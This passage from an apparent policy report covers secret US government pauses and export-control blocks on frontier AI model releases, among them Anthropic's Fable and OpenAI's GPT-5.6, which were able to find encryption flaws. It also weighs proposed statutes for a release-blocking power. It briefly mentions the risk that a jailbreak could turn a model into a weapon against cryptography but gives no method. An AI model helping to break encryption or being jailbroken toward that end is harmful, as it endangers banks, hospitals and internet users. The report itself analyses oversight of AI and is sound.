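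In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) made the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". He named no sources and none of the models, so his report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6. The models he referred to may include GPT-5.6 and Fable. If he meant other models, officials have blocked products that the public has never heard of.

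Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied, while Reuters's sources said all three had. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, but they acknowledged "close consultation" with the government about what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were not publishing their methods. They also appeared to object politely to a pause by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

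On 8 December the NSA told Lotz that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). It said it was helping the laboratories protect their models, research and staff from foreign intelligence services. The statement does not clearly deny the request, because AI as a whole could be advancing at full speed even if one kind of research had stopped.

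### Hazard, speed and disclosure

The government had good reasons to worry about these models. Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins over the summer, and a model that can find flaws in encryption could harm almost everyone who uses the internet. Companies also have a commercial interest in releasing models quickly. In June Anthropic itself supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, though through a legal process that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

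The need for speed was another good reason to act without waiting for a new regulation. If a jailbreak did turn Fable into a weapon, each day of public comment would have given attackers another day to use it. That urgency could justify sending a letter on Friday evening, but not failing to publish the evidence, or at least a summary of it, after the controls had ended and Anthropic had dealt with the risk.

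Secrecy is easiest to justify for encryption. Revealing how to exploit a mathematical weakness before banks and hospitals have changed their systems would help thieves and foreign spies. The public warning did harm even without those details, and Reuters reported a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. But the warning showed that officials could tell people about a danger, and what to do about it, without explaining the method. They could have disclosed the pause in the same way. Foreign governments would have learned that American companies had found something, but they already knew that from the 2 December announcement.

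The security researcher Christopher Soghoian doubted that the restrictions would work, because foreign companies can do the research that Americans cannot. He told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Such a pause could use up much of the American lead in this field, though not in AI generally. Altman, however, called code-breaking "a huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

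The Center for American Progress argued that these measures together amount to licensing, because officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when everyone else may have it, all without a statute. It called the June letter "a stark contradiction" of the promise in Trump's order. This goes too far as a matter of law. The promise covers only one section of the order, the order also leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and Lutnick relied on an export control statute. The charge is more persuasive as a description of how companies have to behave, and the best evidence for it is Kessler's own warning about the tools at his disposal.

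The centre, a liberal policy group, also worried about favouritism. A president could let one party's campaign staff use a new model before an election and keep it from the other party, or could delay a company's model because his family had invested in a competitor. There is no evidence that Trump has done either. But without published criteria, neither voters nor a company that has to wait can tell whether officials found a danger or are retaliating against the company.

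### Proposals for a statute

Most participants in the dispute agree that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release, but they disagree about who should check its use. The centre wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, affected companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The centre described two newly introduced bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

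Anthropic's proposal would bring in a judge earlier. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because it would not require a licence for the evaluators who test models. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

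Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training as well as releases, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In June he had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Outsiders would learn about a dangerous model sooner under his plan than under the current system, since the June controls came three days after Fable's release.

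The events of June show how these approaches differ:

| | Who decides | Who is told | Who can appeal or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter, as used in June | The commerce secretary | The company | A court, but mainly on whether the order exceeded the law |
| Centre for American Progress outline | The executive, temporarily | The public, through mandatory disclosure | A court, and possibly Congress |
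| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | The court, which must see evidence of the risk | A court has to agree before the block begins |
| Amodei's proposals of June and November | The government, informed by outside assessment | Evaluators inside the company | He asked for protection against arbitrary decisions |

Anthropic described the evidence as a few minor flaws that other models could also find. On that evidence, the government would probably have failed to meet the standard in the company's own draft, which required it to show an imminent catastrophe. If Sacks's account was right, that standard might have left a dangerous model on sale while lawyers argued. Under the centre's outline, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but would then have had to defend the decision.

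One compromise would be to follow surveillance law, which lets the attorney general start a wiretap at once in an emergency but requires an application to the surveillance court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would have required Lutnick to go before a judge by 19 June, with details of the jailbreak under seal if necessary. The judge would need technical advice from someone independent of both the company and the agency, and the company would need a lawyer with security clearance present to answer the government's claims.

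An override by Congress would be of limited use, because since *Chadha* it would usually require two thirds of each chamber. If a restriction instead expired after a few weeks unless a court extended it, ending it would not require those votes or the disclosure of a secret to all of Congress. The intelligence committees could still receive the evidence.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to controlled technology. Because the bill would amend the 2018 export control act, decisions under it would probably share that act's exemption from ordinary judicial review. The government's next letter would then have a firmer legal basis, but it would be no easier for a company or a customer to contest.

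Amodei's plan was still a proposal in early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and the centre wanted the new Congress to make hearings a priority if the outgoing Congress held none. Any bill that limits the president's control over AI releases would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
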